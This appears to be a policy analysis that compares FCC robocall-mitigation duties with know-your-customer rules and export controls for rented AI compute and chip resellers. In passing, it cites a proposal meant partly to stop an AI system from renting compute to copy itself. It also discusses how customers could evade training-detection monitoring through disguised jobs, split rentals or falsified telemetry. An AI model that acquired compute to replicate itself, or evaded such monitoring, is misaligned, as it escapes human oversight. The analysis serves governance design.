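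Scammers have also turned to text messages. TNS reported in 2022 that they were adding automated texts to avoid detection. In the FTC's 2025 data, phone calls were the third most common way for fraudsters to reach people, after text and email. This shift could account for some of the decline in scam calls since 2019. It does not explain what happened in 2025, when unwanted calls and texts were both spreading, according to the U.S. PIRG report.

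Police in several countries have made large numbers of arrests. Altwlkany and colleagues describe a joint operation in which Korean and Chinese authorities broke up a phone-fraud syndicate responsible for $1.1 billion in losses. Nigeria arrested 105 people in January 2025 over frauds aimed at Europe, and China indicted more than 67,000 people for telecom fraud in the first eleven months of 2024. The researchers do not link any of this to the number of calls reaching the United States. Prosecutions abroad may have helped, but there is no before-and-after evidence of their effect, as there is for the warranty order.

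### Countries with other rules

Altwlkany and colleagues provide the broadest international comparison. Their decoy network had about 12,000 US numbers and 102,000 in other countries on an average day. Between June 2025 and February 2026, it received 692.6 calls per available US number, about 160 times the 4.25 per number elsewhere.

The true difference is probably smaller. More than 240,000 different US numbers received calls during the study, twenty times as many as were available at any one time, so the set of US numbers changed constantly. Many may have recently belonged to businesses or individuals that callers were still trying to reach. Among numbers that received any calls, those outside the United States received more, an average of 44.8 compared with 34.6 for US numbers.

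Surveys by phone companies give a different ranking. The study cites an estimate by the caller ID company Hiya that Brazilians receive 28 spam calls a month, compared with about 7.5 scam and telemarketing robocalls per American in the U.S. PIRG figures. The Brazilian figure may well include live callers, but it is still a reason to doubt that the problem is uniquely bad in the United States.

Several countries have chosen simpler rules than the American ones:

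- Italian operators have, since November 2025, rejected calls from abroad disguised with Italian numbers, at an average of 7.5 million a day.
- Chile has, since August 2025, required commercial callers to use the prefix 600 for calls that customers have asked for and 809 for unsolicited ones.
- China issued its own national standard for identifying callers, with a starting date of November 2024.

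Canada followed the American approach and required signing from November 2021.

Under Italy's alternative rule, operators don't have to judge whether a foreign provider is trustworthy, as US gateway providers do. But a similar rule in the United States would block calls from a Manila call center that legitimately displays a US retailer's number, unless regulators made an exception. Scammers could also get around the rule by no longer pretending to be local, though they might then fool fewer people.

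None of these figures shows that another country's rules reduced fraud. The 7.5 million rejected calls measure how often callers tried, and South Korea's experience is a reason not to treat blocked calls as success. The country's largest carrier reported blocking 250 million spam and scam calls in 2025, but national losses to phone fraud had reached a five-year high the year before. The high American numbers don't prove that US rules failed either, since the United States may have adopted so many rules because it already had heavy calling.

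### The dispute over effectiveness

The best argument for the regime is that enforcement works where authorities apply it. The warranty calls nearly disappeared, the FTC's targets mostly stopped, and scam robocalls appear to be well below their 2019 level. The Industry Traceback Group can also argue that callers have had to change their methods, for example by switching to more expensive SIM boxes. Raising the cost of fraud has some value even if the number of calls stays the same.

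The National Consumer Law Center and its allies reply that the regime still lets providers earn money from scam calls. They can point to the wholesalers that kept carrying SK Teleco's traffic after repeated tracebacks. U.S. PIRG adds that fewer than half of the 9,242 phone companies on file with the FCC in September 2025 had fully installed the required anti-robocall software. The PIRG figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because some companies have no network on which to install the software, and a company can install it and still serve scammers.

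Carriers as a group earn little from scam robocalls. If people answered a quarter of July 2026's estimated 1.2 billion scam robocalls, and carriers billed 12 seconds for each at a penny a minute, all the carriers at one step of the call path would together have earned about $600,000 that month. Reported losses to phone fraud averaged $92 million a month in 2025. Longer conversations would raise the carriers' income, but the industry as a whole could afford to give up this business. But the money goes disproportionately to a few providers, and some of them may have little other income. This supports both the consumer groups' view that voluntary caution is not enough and the industry's view that new rules should concentrate on the worst carriers.

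The two sides disagree less about signing. YouMail's *U.S. Phones Received Over 4.3 Billion Robocalls in June* (2022) found almost the same volume as in June 2021, the month of the main signing deadline, and concluded that the rule had made little overall difference. Wang and colleagues say that robocalls reached a record 5.5 billion in October 2022. YouMail's table gives only 4.57 billion for that month, well below the 5.66 billion of October 2019, but it also shows no lasting fall.

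Wang and colleagues explain the disappointing results in a similar way. They argue that a signature authenticates the carrier, not the caller, and point out that signatures are lost on older networks. They propose having the recipient's phone check the displayed number by calling it back, which would catch spoofing but not the Florida firm, since it rents real numbers.

Prasad and colleagues found that callers adapted by obtaining legitimate numbers and finding carriers to sign their calls. The share of unsolicited calls on the researchers' lines that carried a signature rose from about 60% in November 2021 to about 80% by May 2024. They recommended strict checks on customers and upstream providers to make such numbers harder to get.

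### Crediting the provider duties

Provider duties helped stop the campaigns that investigators identified. Traceback led investigators to the carriers, and the threat of being blocked gave those carriers a reason to act. Without that threat, Ohio's lawsuit might have ended like earlier cases, in a judgment that nobody could collect. The evidence is much weaker for the general duties to file a mitigation plan and know one's customers, because no study has compared providers that followed them well with providers that did not.

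If the mass removals of August 2025 reduced illegal calls, the effect was either small or short-lived. Robocalls reached a multi-year low two months after the removals, according to Telecompetitor, and stayed below the previous year's level for much of 2026. But the FCC had not linked most of the removed companies to illegal calls. Volume also rose again in November and December, and by July 2026 it had returned to its level just before the removals.

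Researchers could have gathered better evidence because the FCC imposed the same duties on different kinds of provider at different times. For example, it required gateway providers to know their upstream providers a year before it required the same of domestic wholesalers. Researchers with traceback records could have checked whether illegal traffic fell first among gateways and later among wholesalers. They would have needed to know where each call entered the network, which the Industry Traceback Group records but does not publish in full.

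The FCC (2026) has since outlined a public scorecard, based on existing data, of how effectively individual providers deal with robocalls. It is meant to help consumers choose a phone company. If it also covered wholesalers and the FCC measured providers the same way each year, it would allow a comparison of each provider's traffic before and after a new duty took effect, which the national totals do not allow.

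## 2021–2026: Customer checks for rented computing power

Phone companies have had at least a loosely worded duty to know their customers since the FCC's 2020 order, but US companies that rent out computing power still have no general duty to find out who is using it. The Department of Commerce proposed one in January 2024 but has apparently never finalized it. The government has relied instead on export controls, which restrict where advanced AI chips may go, and in November 2026 it extended them to data centers that rent large numbers of chips to Chinese companies.

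### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules to counter hacking by making US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, added foreign resellers and the training of large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control agency, proposed a single rule for both orders in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

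The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that foreign hackers rent American servers, use them to steal data or attack critical infrastructure, and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are, so investigators who serve a legal demand on the US supplier may learn nothing about the hacker.

The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents processing, storage or networks and chooses what software to run. This includes free trials, a share of one machine, and a whole machine, so it would cover rented AI chips. Each US provider would have to write a customer identification program. The provider would collect every new customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and use them to decide whether the customer was American. If the customer was foreign,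 the provider would have to verify its identity and that of anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. The provider could choose its own methods as long as they gave it a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. It would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

The duty would end once a provider concluded that a customer and all its owners were American. A foreign hacker would therefore gain a lot from using an American front company with a plausible owner, and the provider would have only its "reasonable due diligence" to detect the deception.

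### Foreign resellers, training runs and bans

Suppose a US cloud company rents AI chips to a reseller in Singapore, which rents some of them to a software firm in Jakarta. Under the proposal, the US company could deal with the reseller only if the reseller had a customer identification program that met the same standard. The reseller, not the US company, would verify the Jakarta firm. The US company would list its foreign resellers for Commerce, certify their programs every year, and give Commerce a copy of any program within ten days of a request.

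If the US company received evidence that the reseller was not running its program or making a good-faith effort to prevent hacking, it would have to take steps to close the account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. Like the FCC's duty to know the upstream provider, this would make a supplier answer for its direct customer's conduct without having to identify that customer's customers. A reseller in the United States would count as a provider and need its own program, though it could agree with its supplier to adopt the supplier's program.

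The proposal is less clear about longer chains. If the Jakarta firm rented some of its 300 chips to someone else, the definition of a foreign reseller seems broad enough to include the firm. But the US company would have no contract with it and might not know it existed.

BIS knew little about the resale trade it wanted to regulate. It described hackers' use of resellers without naming a case, and could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were because cloud companies keep that information confidential. Its upper estimate of how many US companies the rule would affect included about 25 core cloud providers and the 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau counts as telecommunications resellers, though BIS acknowledged that most of the 1,812 probably don't resell cloud services. It estimated the rule's annualised cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million.

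The AI provisions would require a provider to report any transaction that it knew could result in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for hacking. "Knowledge" would include awareness of a high probability that this could happen, as well as willful avoidance of the facts. The provider would have 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of computing operations, the dates of the training run, the type of chip, and the measures protecting the finished model from theft. Foreign resellers would send the same reports to their US supplier, which would pass them to Commerce. The supplier would have to suspend a reseller that still failed to comply after a warning. BIS left the technical definition of a reportable model to later notices, so a cloud company could not have told from the proposal which training runs would count.

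Commerce could also bar or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for everyone in a foreign country, if it found a pattern of hacking through US cloud services. It could apply such a ban to a reseller. Before choosing a measure, it would have to consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, and consider the harm to US providers and legitimate business. Providers would not have to act until 180 days after the decision, which would expire after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. Without an extension, a ban might bind providers for only about six months, after a delay that gave hackers time to move.

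A company that broke the rules would face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. Willful violations could bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

None of this has taken effect. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) records that President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and for the specific instructions on foreign resellers. The 2021 order appears to remain in force. The notice does not record its revocation, and a March 2026 Federal Register notice again lists it among the measures against foreign hacking. Commerce could therefore still finalize the requirement for basic identity checks, but FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an online record of the rulemaking,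 shows no final rule.

### Checking only the largest users

A hacker may need only one cheap server, so BIS refused to exempt small providers and set no minimum size for the identity checks. Checks aimed at the most capable AI models can be more selective, because training such a model takes a very large number of chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed checks that would cover both American and foreign customers, but only above a threshold of total computing operations.

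Providers already have the information to apply such a threshold, because they bill by the hour for each chip. A customer that rents 1,000 chips for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that figure by the chip's hourly speed gives the most operations the customer could have performed. The provider need not look at the customer's code or data. It would start the checks before a customer reached the threshold, even if the customer was adding capacity gradually.

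Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost $50 million by one estimate and which only a handful of models had reached. They also reported that training requirements were doubling every six to 12 months. At that pace, the largest models would use eight to 64 times as much computing after three years, so a fixed threshold would soon apply to many ordinary developers. They wanted the government and industry to review the threshold regularly. It might also need to be lowered if more efficient training methods made a dangerous model possible with less computing.

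Above the threshold, a provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identification numbers of the owners and key staff. It would check these details against government registries, ask what the customer would use the computing power for, and watch for use that did not match the answer. It would report customers who fit a high-risk profile, such as those whose source of money was unclear. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to check that a customer was a legitimate legal entity, partly to stop an AI system from renting computing power to copy itself.

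Only one item in their list of possible requirements covers resale. It would have providers investigate the details of "sublessors of the compute" where relevant, but it doesn't specify when that would be or how far along a chain of resellers providers should look.

A threshold also gives customers a reason to divide their work. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 a day, so some of their customers split deposits between days and accounts. An AI developer could similarly split a project among several cloud companies, each of which would see a customer below the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, but antitrust law may restrict this between competitors. Resale creates the opposite problem, because what looks to a supplier like one enormous customer may be a reseller serving hundreds of small customers or a single very large one.

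Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) extended the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposing that cloud providers protect AI models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers report, and cut off those who break the rules. Much of the verification would depend on workload classification, which means using billing information and basic technical data to work out whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. They think providers can probably do this with the data they have, but would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what data went into a model or whether the developer tested it for dangers. They also acknowledge that classification needs to become harder to evade.

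Workload classification could partly make up for weak identity checks on resellers. If one hidden customer used all 1,000 of the Singapore reseller's chips for a single training run, the US company that owns the machines might see the pattern. This would give the company a reason to ask about the customer, though it would not identify them. If the reseller divided the chips among many customers, their activity would be much harder to interpret.

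### Export controls reach rented chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company could still use them by renting them in another country. BIS narrowed this gap in November 2023 by requiring a license to export such chips to any company that was headquartered in China or had a parent headquartered there, wherever that company was located. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that this requirement still applied. A Chinese company therefore needed a license to equip its own data center in Malaysia, but the rule did not cover chips it rented in a Malaysian company's data center.

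The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further. According to JD Supra, one provision would have required certain buyers to promise not to transfer computing power outside a list of approved countries, including by renting out access. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS has also warned, according to the Compute Law Blog, that giving restricted users remote access can trigger a license requirement. That leaves suppliers to judge which customers are a problem and how hard to look for them.

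In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider exports of some advanced chips to China and Macau case by case, subject to conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that applicants must describe the buyer's procedures for preventing unauthorised remote access and list any intended remote users in China and several other countries. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a buyer that rents out the chips must also keep the models trained on them from users not disclosed on the license, unless BIS agrees. These conditions require a supplier to find out about its customer's customers, but only for exports the policy covers.

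The broadest measure took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its purpose as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

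- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating of chip speed, and data centers that are networked to work as one count together.
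- Data centers that already provided such companies with significant computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered companies.

The chips covered by the January 2026 policy have a rating below 21,000, so a data center could rent at least 571 of them to Chinese companies before crossing the threshold. The rule is based on the chips' speed, whereas Egan and Heim would measure how much computing they do. A customer that rents 400 chips for a year gets almost five times as much computing as one that rents 1,000 for a month, but if the chips are rated close to 21,000, only the second rental would need a license.

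Whether the rule applies to a Chinese user hidden behind a reseller depends largely on what the companies in the chain know. Suppose a Malaysian data center rents 800 chips to the Singapore reseller, which rents them all to an AI laboratory in Shanghai. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" Chinese companies and applies if the use of the chips changes after their export, so renting through a reseller does not by itself exempt the chips. But the data center may see only the reseller's name. Export law, like the 2024 proposal, treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so a data center that asks nothing about a reseller's customers takes a risk, although the government would still have to show that it ignored something.

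Congress has also considered legislation. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by the data center services company Introl. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer's complaint that China can avoid the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, which mainly helps companies that already want to report a customer. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the much stricter November rule as "an important step".

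### Objections and replies

Commerce received 21 comments after it first asked about identity checks in September 2021. Many commenters supported keeping records on customers, but most expected the requirements to burden providers. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements for IaaS Providers*, a law firm's analysis of the 2024 text, warned that the rules would bring the technology industry a type of regulation more common in finance. BIS replied that many providers already collected most of the information and could design programs to suit their size and risks. It also offered to exempt providers from the identity checks if they had strong programs to detect and stop abuse, including effective oversight of their resellers. Some commenters opposed any exemptions, saying they would weaken the order's purpose.

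Some commenters also thought identity checks would fail because skilled hackers know how to avoid them. The flexibility BIS offered makes the checks cheaper but no harder to evade, since a hacker with a convincing shell company can satisfy a flexible program as easily as a rigid one. Monitoring what customers do with the machines addresses this problem better, and the exemption would have rewarded providers for doing it.

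Other commenters feared that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies. Egan and Heim thought that the United States' lead in cloud services and chips could give it broad influence at first, but that the scheme would need international support in the longer term. Heim and colleagues consider multilateral adoption essential. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this problem by applying to cloud companies based on the chips they use instead of their nationality, so a customer cannot escape it by switching from an American data center to a Malaysian one that uses the same chips. The rule could still push Chinese companies toward Chinese chips. Egan and Heim had raised this objection to a blanket ban on cloud access, arguing that a supplier can see how much computing a customer rents and shut it off at any time, but cannot take back a chip it has sold. A licensing rule with a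 threshold preserves some of this ability to monitor and cut off customers if BIS grants licenses.

Commenters asked BIS to respect European and Californian data protection law. BIS decided not to require national identification numbers, which it considered unnecessary and unduly burdensome, and would have limited access to the records to people who needed them. Egan and Heim would collect more sensitive information, including those numbers, but from far fewer customers. They expected significant industry backlash if providers had to inspect customers' work, which some cloud services make technically impossible. They therefore preferred to use the number of chip-hours and how a customer wanted its chips connected, both of which a provider learns when it takes the order.

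### Banking as the model

Most of these schemes borrow from banking. Egan and Heim based theirs on the rules against money laundering, and they treat the history of those rules as a warning about enforcement. For more than a decade after 1972, US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Compliance has also become expensive, costing US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

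Heim and colleagues listed earlier cases in which governments had used private companies to apply public rules. They named banks, airlines that verify passengers' identities, and communications companies that in some countries must retain records of their customers' activities. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2024 only that similar checks existed in "other industries". Neither gave the robocall rules as an example.

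## How far the robocall duties fit compute resellers

Nobody appears to have published a plan for applying the FCC's robocall duties, as a set, to rented computing power. Comparing the two industries duty by duty therefore relies largely on inference, though research on compute providers helps establish what a supplier can see and shut off.

Suppose a developer wants to train a large AI model and rents 10,000 advanced chips for 90 days from Reseller B. Reseller B owns no chips. It rents them from Reseller A, which rents them from a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run very large data centers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the developer pays $43.2 million. Heim and colleagues assessed what providers know and how easily a customer could disguise it. The table applies their assessment to this chain.

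| Information | Who would have it | How easily the developer could disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name, address and means of payment | Reseller B | Fairly easily |
| Number of chips and hours rented | All three sellers | With great difficulty, if at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | The hyperscaler | Possible, but the work would probably slow down |
| Code and training data | The developer | No need, since suppliers do not normally see them |

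The hyperscaler resembles a wholesale phone carrier, which can count everything that crosses its network but can identify only its own customer. Resale may further reduce what the hyperscaler can see, because a reseller that wants to run the machines its own way can rent them as "bare metal", supplying all the software itself. The hyperscaler then loses most of the software readings from inside each machine, although it still controls the network and can measure electricity use.

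### A register and a ban on unlisted resellers

With a register like the Robocall Mitigation Database, the hyperscaler could rent chips to Reseller A for resale only if A were listed, and A could supply Reseller B only if B were listed too. To check, each seller would need the buyer's name and an honest answer about whether the buyer plans to resell. Heim and colleagues went further and suggested that governments might license compute providers as they license the operators of critical infrastructure.

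The telephone register filled up with filings that nobody had read. A compute register could avoid this by covering only companies that resell large clusters. If 500 such companies filed, reviewing every filing at the FCC's estimate of 75 minutes each would take 625 hours, or about four months of one person's work. The 500 is illustrative, since the Commerce Department could not estimate how many foreign resellers exist.

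Concealed resale would be harder to solve. Reseller B could tell Reseller A that it was an ordinary customer with a big project, and the bill would look the same either way.

The register would also miss developers that do not rent compute from an independent provider. Several leading AI companies run their own data centers or have close financial ties to a provider. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and developer with such ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and they suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. A phone scammer cannot avoid outside companies in the same way, because the victim's own carrier always delivers the call.

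### A signed statement about the customer

Reseller B could sign a statement about how well it knows the developer, and Reseller A could pass this to the hyperscaler along with its own statement about Reseller B. Each seller could grade its customer "verified" if it had confirmed the customer's identity and plans, "identified" if it had confirmed only the identity, and "unknown user" if the customer would rent the chips to people the seller had not checked.

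This should work better for computing than for calls in one respect. A provider must grade a call instantly, but Reseller B would have weeks to investigate a $43 million order and could correct its statement during the rental.

Reseller A could still refuse to pass the statement on. Phone signatures also get lost on older links, and *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes the industry's proposed remedy of sending the signature over a separate path. Reseller B could likewise file its statement directly with the hyperscaler or the register. This would also keep Reseller B's customer list away from Reseller A, which might want to poach the developer.

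The more serious weakness is that a signature proves who made a statement, not whether it is true. Commsrisk complains that nobody has written rules for the people who must judge whether a phone customer is genuine, and that many businesses rely on another company's checks. In the compute chain, all three sellers could hold a signed statement about the developer when only Reseller B had checked, and Reseller B could lose its largest order by checking too thoroughly. Even a conscientious seller would struggle to confirm the customer's plans. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a provider can collect a statement of intended use but may find it difficult to verify.

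Computing offers one kind of evidence that telephony lacks. With "confidential computing", hardware can verify particular facts about a job without revealing the customer's code or data. A developer might use it to prove that it had run a required safety test. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. Nor would the techniques identify the developer.

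### A 24-hour trace

Suppose the developer used a few of its machines to break into a hospital's network. The hospital's logs might show an internet address and a time. The hyperscaler could use these to identify Reseller A, which could name Reseller B, which could name the developer. If each of the three took its full 24 hours, the trace would last three days. Most of the records needed already exist, because providers track which customer had which machine to bill for it, sometimes by the second.

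A task force of state attorneys general has already sent robocall warning letters to 37 voice providers, including DigitalOcean, which rents out cloud servers, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The task force alleged that the companies had knowingly or recklessly let unlawful robocalls through.

A trace would be much less useful against a dangerous model. A phone traceback begins with a recorded call, but someone who finds a harmful model online usually can't tell which chips trained it. The trace would have to start from a tip, an intelligence report or a supplier's own suspicion. By then the rental might have been over for months, and Reseller B might have closed.

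When a company is missing, the Industry Traceback Group holds the provider that named it responsible. The same rule would make Reseller A answer for Reseller B's disappearance, giving Reseller A a reason to find out who owns Reseller B before taking the order. The rule would not recover the developer's name unless Reseller A or a regulator had kept a copy of Reseller B's records.

### Vetting and monitoring resellers

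Vetting fits compute better than any of the other duties. Few resellers handle thousands of chips, just as there are few phone companies compared with subscribers. Compute resellers can also afford more thorough vetting than phone wholesalers can. A $50,000 investigation would cost about 0.1% of the developer's bill, whereas a campaign of 100,000 robocalls may bring a wholesaler only $50.

Egan and Heim add that customers usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, so suppliers know about them in advance. For customers who add capacity gradually, they suggest warning them at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold for identity checks, and cutting off access if they reach the threshold without completing the checks. A hyperscaler could require Reseller A to apply the same steps to its own customers, but the hyperscaler would still depend on Reseller A's honesty. Gear Live, a technology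 news site, asks how a data center operator in Thailand is supposed to know who is behind a Singaporean intermediary.

Monitoring could provide an independent check. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested whether suppliers could recognise AI training when a customer tried to disguise it. Two studies have since done so. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings such as power, temperature and memory use, without looking at code or data. Their software distinguished training from other work about 98% of the time overall, but its accuracy on the hardest disguised jobs ranged from 43% to 87%. They tested machines with up to eight chips, so the results may not hold for a cluster of 10,000.

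A reseller that controls the software on bare-metal machines could falsify the readings this method relies on. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables, and identified the type of work with 97% accuracy. They tested only one chip and point out that an outside inspector would need physical access. The hyperscaler already has that access because it runs the building.

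Even an accurate classifier would raise many false alarms. Suppose the hyperscaler monitors 1,000 rentals whose customers say they are not training models, and 20 of them are lying. With the 3% false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari report, the 980 honest customers would set off about 29 alarms, and the 20 liars would set off at most 20. A true alarm would show only that a customer was training a model, which is usually legal. Phone carriers have the same problem with short calls, which may be scams or appointment reminders, but a carrier can listen to a recording that a recipient has reported, while the hyperscaler would have to ask Reseller A about the customer.

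Developers could also split a job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that one actor may be coordinating many apparently separate cloud customers. Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold would make splitting difficult. If regulators set the threshold just above the compute used for current models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to spread its work across more than ten providers.

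Resellers weaken that argument, because ten of them could rent from the same hyperscaler and each appear to be below the threshold, even though their chips sat in one building. The hyperscaler could catch this by adding up the computing done on machines that exchange a lot of data. Heim and colleagues note that such traffic suggests a single job, even when the supplier cannot tell what the job is. A rule that counted computing only by customer account would miss the combined total.

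As in the SK Teleco case, a supplier that acted on a warning would lose a paying customer, and Reseller B's order is worth far more. A compute rule would need to specify which warnings require action and how soon.

### An order to cut off a reseller

A supplier can stop a customer's work almost at once. Heim and colleagues rate this as "highly feasible" and note that providers can already restrict customers who break their terms of service. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research group LawAI, compares stopping a customer's work to a bank freezing an account. An order that bound every supplier would prevent the developer or Reseller B from moving to another supplier. The regulator would need to know which suppliers serve Reseller B and which other companies its owners control.

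The FCC's procedure would be far too slow for compute resellers. Belthrough's removal took 183 days, twice as long as the developer's entire rental. Removing a phone company late still prevents its future calls, but cutting off the developer after 90 days would not affect the finished model, which the developer could have copied elsewhere.

An order during training would do more, but the developer could save the unfinished model and continue with another supplier. Heim and colleagues mention this kind of evasion, in which a customer trains a model in stages at several providers. To prevent it, the order would have to name the developer as well as Reseller B, and even then it would not bind a foreign supplier outside US control.

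The government would also need a legal basis to order a cutoff for safety reasons. The emergency powers behind the US proposals for customer checks concern transactions with foreign persons. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the Act, too, concerns access by foreign persons. If the developer and both resellers were American, the government would probably need new legislation.

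A mistaken order would be expensive. An idle cluster of this size would cost $480,000 a day in rent alone, and if the order covered all of Reseller B's business, its other customers would lose their machines too. But a compute regulator could be more selective than the FCC. Heim and colleagues suggest stopping only the suspect job or reducing the customer's capacity during an investigation. Freezing one cluster for 48 hours would still cost $960,000 in rent, but the developer, if cleared, could resume from a saved copy.

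Returning under another name would be harder for a reseller than for a VoIP company, because the reseller would have to persuade a supplier to trust it with tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips. But it could start with smaller orders or buy an existing reseller with a good record.

### Kraakman's conditions applied to compute

Kraakman thought it proper to penalise gatekeepers when direct penalties fail, gatekeepers lack enough reason to act on their own, they can reliably prevent the wrong, and they can detect it at reasonable cost. Illegal robocalls meet the first condition, but compute meets it only in some cases. A front company for a foreign military may be beyond the reach of US courts, but an American developer that can spend $43 million on one project probably has an address, investors and assets. The government could regulate that developer directly and use the developer's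 suppliers mainly to check its reports.

The precedent also fits only where there is illegal conduct to prevent. Congress had made many robocalls illegal long before it required carriers to help stop them, but training a powerful model is not in itself an offence in the United States. Suppliers can reasonably answer for customers who break export controls or hack other companies. If they also had to answer for "dangerous" training, they would have to decide what counts as dangerous unless Congress defined it first.

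Resellers lack private incentives to turn customers away. A hyperscaler has more reason to be cautious because it has a reputation and a large lawful business to protect, but it may also own part of the developer that is its customer.

The evidence on reliability is mixed. *Mapping AI Policy* says that most developers use infrastructure from a handful of cloud companies, the largest of which are headquartered in the United States. Regulators can watch a few large companies more closely than thousands of telephone filers. But anyone with a contract and a website can become a reseller, and the paper warns that where entry is easy, rules that bind only established companies may send business to less scrupulous ones.

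Foreign supply would leave a bigger gap in rules for compute resellers than it does in robocall rules. Every call to an American phone must reach an American carrier, however many foreign companies handle it first, but a developer can train a model entirely in another country without dealing with a US company. The US government can partly close this gap by attaching conditions to chip exports. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes export licenses that restrict remote use by customers headquartered in China, Russia and several other countries. These conditions still apply once the chips are in a foreign data center, and phone regulators have no similar way to control a call abroad, but the conditions don't affect chips made without American technology.

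The burden of detection depends on what suppliers must look for. Their bills already show the number of chips and hours. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, suppliers would have to see the developer's work, and *Mapping AI Policy* warns that even detailed tracking of activity could expose trade secrets.

The same paper discusses a principle from accident law, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In this chain, that would be more than one company. Reseller B can identify the developer most cheaply because it negotiates the contract, while the hyperscaler is best placed to measure the whole cluster and shut it down. Reseller A contributes little except the record connecting Reseller B to the hyperscaler, so it could have a lighter duty as long as it keeps that record and answers for Reseller B if Reseller B disappears.

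### When one miss may matter

The FCC writes that its measures are "only as effective as the voice service providers that implement them". Many providers have implemented them badly, but scam robocalls still appear to have fallen since 2019. Partial success is worth having here because the total harm is the sum of many small losses, and each call that a carrier stops may prevent one.

Some harms from rented computing are spread over many separate acts, so stopping most of those acts can prevent much of the harm. If export controls aim to limit how much computing Chinese companies can use, stopping 90% of prohibited rentals achieves most of that aim. Hacking from rented servers also consists of many separate attacks.

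A single model that could help people make biological weapons would be a different kind of risk from robocalls. Suppose ten developers each try to train one, and the checks have an independent 90% chance of stopping each attempt. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the checks had a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, that would fall to about 10%, but no robocall measure has been shown to work nearly that well across the whole network.

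If Reseller A relied on Reseller B's statement and the hyperscaler relied on Reseller A's, the three sellers' checks would not be independent. If each seller had a 70% chance of noticing a bad customer, close to 30% of bad customers could get past all three, compared with 2.7% if the checks were independent. An independent measurement by the hyperscaler would therefore add more protection than a third copy of the same identity document.

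Supporters can argue that this is the wrong test because the alternative is no check at all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access a path of least resistance for companies that cannot buy restricted chips. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that verifying cloud customers and reporting them to the government would close the gap that let Chinese entities use restricted computing undetected.

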